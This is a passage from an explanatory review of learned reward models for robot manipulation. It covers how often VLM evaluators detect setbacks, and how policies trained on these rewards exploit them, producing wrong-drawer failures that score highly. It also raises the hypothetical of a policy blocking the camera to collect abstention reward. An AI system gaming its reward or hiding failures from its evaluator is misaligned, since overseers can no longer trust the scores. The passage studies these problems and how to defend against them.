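All these scores are low, and the two general models have particular trouble with broken constraints. Part of the reason is that a wrong placement looks like a right one. In the recordings, the task state falls 54 times after the robot puts something in the wrong place. General VLMs detected at most 6% of these falls when given the whole video in order. When they compared two frames at a time, they detected 4% to 35%, barely more than if they had predicted falls at random at their usual rate. They were much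 better at detecting dropped objects, which look like setbacks whatever the instruction is.

Specialised models responded to wrong placements more often. Robometer's detection rate was 19 percentage points above its usual rate of predicting falls, but no specialised model detected more than half of these placements.

Robometer did better with lost achievements, detecting 55% of them, while RoboReward detected none. But the 66 falls of this kind come from only seven attempts, so these percentages could change considerably with more recordings.

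The models do better on final scores. Of 34 failed attempts with a missing effect or broken constraint, Robometer gave only 9% a final score as high as its median for completed attempts at the same task. Flora-Rewarder did so for 3% and VLAC-Cut for 50%, although VLAC-Cut was the best specialised single-camera model at detecting falls. A model can therefore score finished attempts well without tracking what happens during them.

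Robometer's low figure is consistent with its failure with the drawers. The threshold is high, since half of the completed attempts score below it, and probably few of the 34 failures involved two nearly identical objects side by side.

### Elapsed time and missing evidence

Moment-by-moment scores tend to follow how long the robot has been working more closely than what it has achieved. Liang and colleagues examined 131 attempts in which the task state fell at some point or never reached completion. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, scores correlated better with elapsed time than with the task state on most of these attempts. Robometer's scores did so on 75% of the attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol's on 39%. The tendency is weak, though, since the median difference between the two correlations was at most 0.05 for every evaluator.

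Hiding the decisive part of the scene made 24 of 26 single-camera evaluators less accurate. When nothing relevant to the task was visible, six of seven general VLMs still reported progress in 55% to 99% of comparisons between two frames. However, the prompt allowed only "closer" or "further" as answers, with no option for uncertainty. When the same models scored whole videos, where they could repeat a value, their estimates stayed nearly constant.

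### How accurate a reward needs to be

Liang and colleagues conclude that how accurate a reward model must be depends on how strongly a decision optimises the reward. Selecting good recordings requires the least accuracy and shaping a policy requires the most. Monitoring a robot is in between, because the scores must fall when something goes wrong.

Current models are already useful for selecting completed attempts. In RRM-Bench-1K, 47% of all attempts were fully complete. The share rose to 100% among the tenth that Robometer scored highest and 93% among the tenth that RoboReward scored highest, even though RoboReward missed almost every fall in the task state.

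But the same reward model can be excellent at selecting attempts from one collection and poor at selecting them from another. The drawer recordings in *CriticHack* included thousands of wrong-object failures from policies trained for high scores, and such failures filled most of the top places in Robometer's ranking. Ranking finished attempts is easy only when the collection contains few of the mistakes that the model overrates. Repeatedly selecting high-scoring attempts and retraining the policy on them also optimises against the reward, though more slowly.

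Liang and colleagues find that no evaluator they tested meets the demands of shaping and monitoring. Learned rewards can still help training, since policies in several experiments, including *CriticHack*'s, succeeded more often with them. But this finding means that a rising success rate isn't enough to show that the reward is safe to optimise.

### Training on failures

Adding failures to the training data greatly improved Robometer's rankings, but the kind of failure matters. VLAC-Cut was trained on recordings with failures, setbacks and recoveries, yet it detected only 15% of lost achievements. Robometer, also trained on many failures, still confuses one drawer with another. *CriticHack* recommends adding examples in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

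Failure examples can also help without retraining. Tian and colleagues put examples of failed attempts in GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of the failures hardly changed its agreement with people. Adding videos of them improved agreement by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding moment-by-moment scores for the videos improved it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks as the test attempts, so the gains may not carry over to tasks without recorded failures.

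*CriticHack* provides the most direct evidence that labelled failures can prevent exploitation. It trained a success classifier for the drawer task on 384 labelled attempts and multiplied the classifier's output by Robometer's score. In the second drawer layout, training with Robometer alone raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. With the combined reward, success rose by 15.5 points and wrong-object failures fell by 0.6. The classifier alone did equally well, so Robometer added nothing measurable here. However, the classifier requires the task-specific labelling that a general reward model should avoid.

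Another fix needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, the team put every object that the instruction didn't name back where it started, rendered the images again and gave them to Robometer. An attempt that opened the wrong drawer then looked as if it had done nothing. Success in the first drawer layout rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, almost the same as with the simulator's own measure. The method requires a simulator during training, and it hides accidental damage, because a mug that the robot knocks over is upright again in the images Robometer receives.

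### Updating the reward and abstaining

A researcher can update the reward as the policy changes instead of keeping it frozen. RL-VLM-F does this by labelling new images throughout training. *PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, 2025) learns to estimate progress from unlabelled videos and refines its estimates as the policy trains. Its policies performed well on six Meta-World tasks without any reward from the simulator. This shows that learning with an updated reward is practical, but it is only indirect evidence that the updates stop the policy from exploiting the reward.

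Updating a reward model can correct a mistake only if the new training signal is right where the model was wrong. A VLM that can't tell the upper drawer from the middle one will repeat the error when it labels more attempts. The classifier in *CriticHack* had reliable labels from the simulator, and three-quarters of its training attempts came from policies at earlier stages of the project, including some that had trained on learned rewards. Its success suggests that correct labels for the failures policies produce are valuable, although the classifier stayed frozen during the final training.

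Letting an evaluator report that it can't judge a video would address a different problem, the lack of evidence in the video, but none of the interfaces in RRM-Bench-1K allows this. Adding cameras is a partial substitute. On recordings from three cameras, four versions of Robo-Dopamine improved when given all three views, and the other cameras could make up for a poor main view.

Some researchers propose estimating a model's uncertainty instead of collecting more failures. Tian and colleagues reply that if a model has only seen successes, measuring how often it accepts failures is very hard. Uncertainty estimates may also miss confident mistakes, such as a high score for a clearly visible but wrong drawer.

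A learning algorithm would also need a rule for how much reward to give an abstention. If an abstention received more reward than a visible failure, a policy could increase its reward by blocking the camera whenever an attempt went badly. Counting abstentions as failures would remove that incentive, but would penalise successful attempts that the camera missed.
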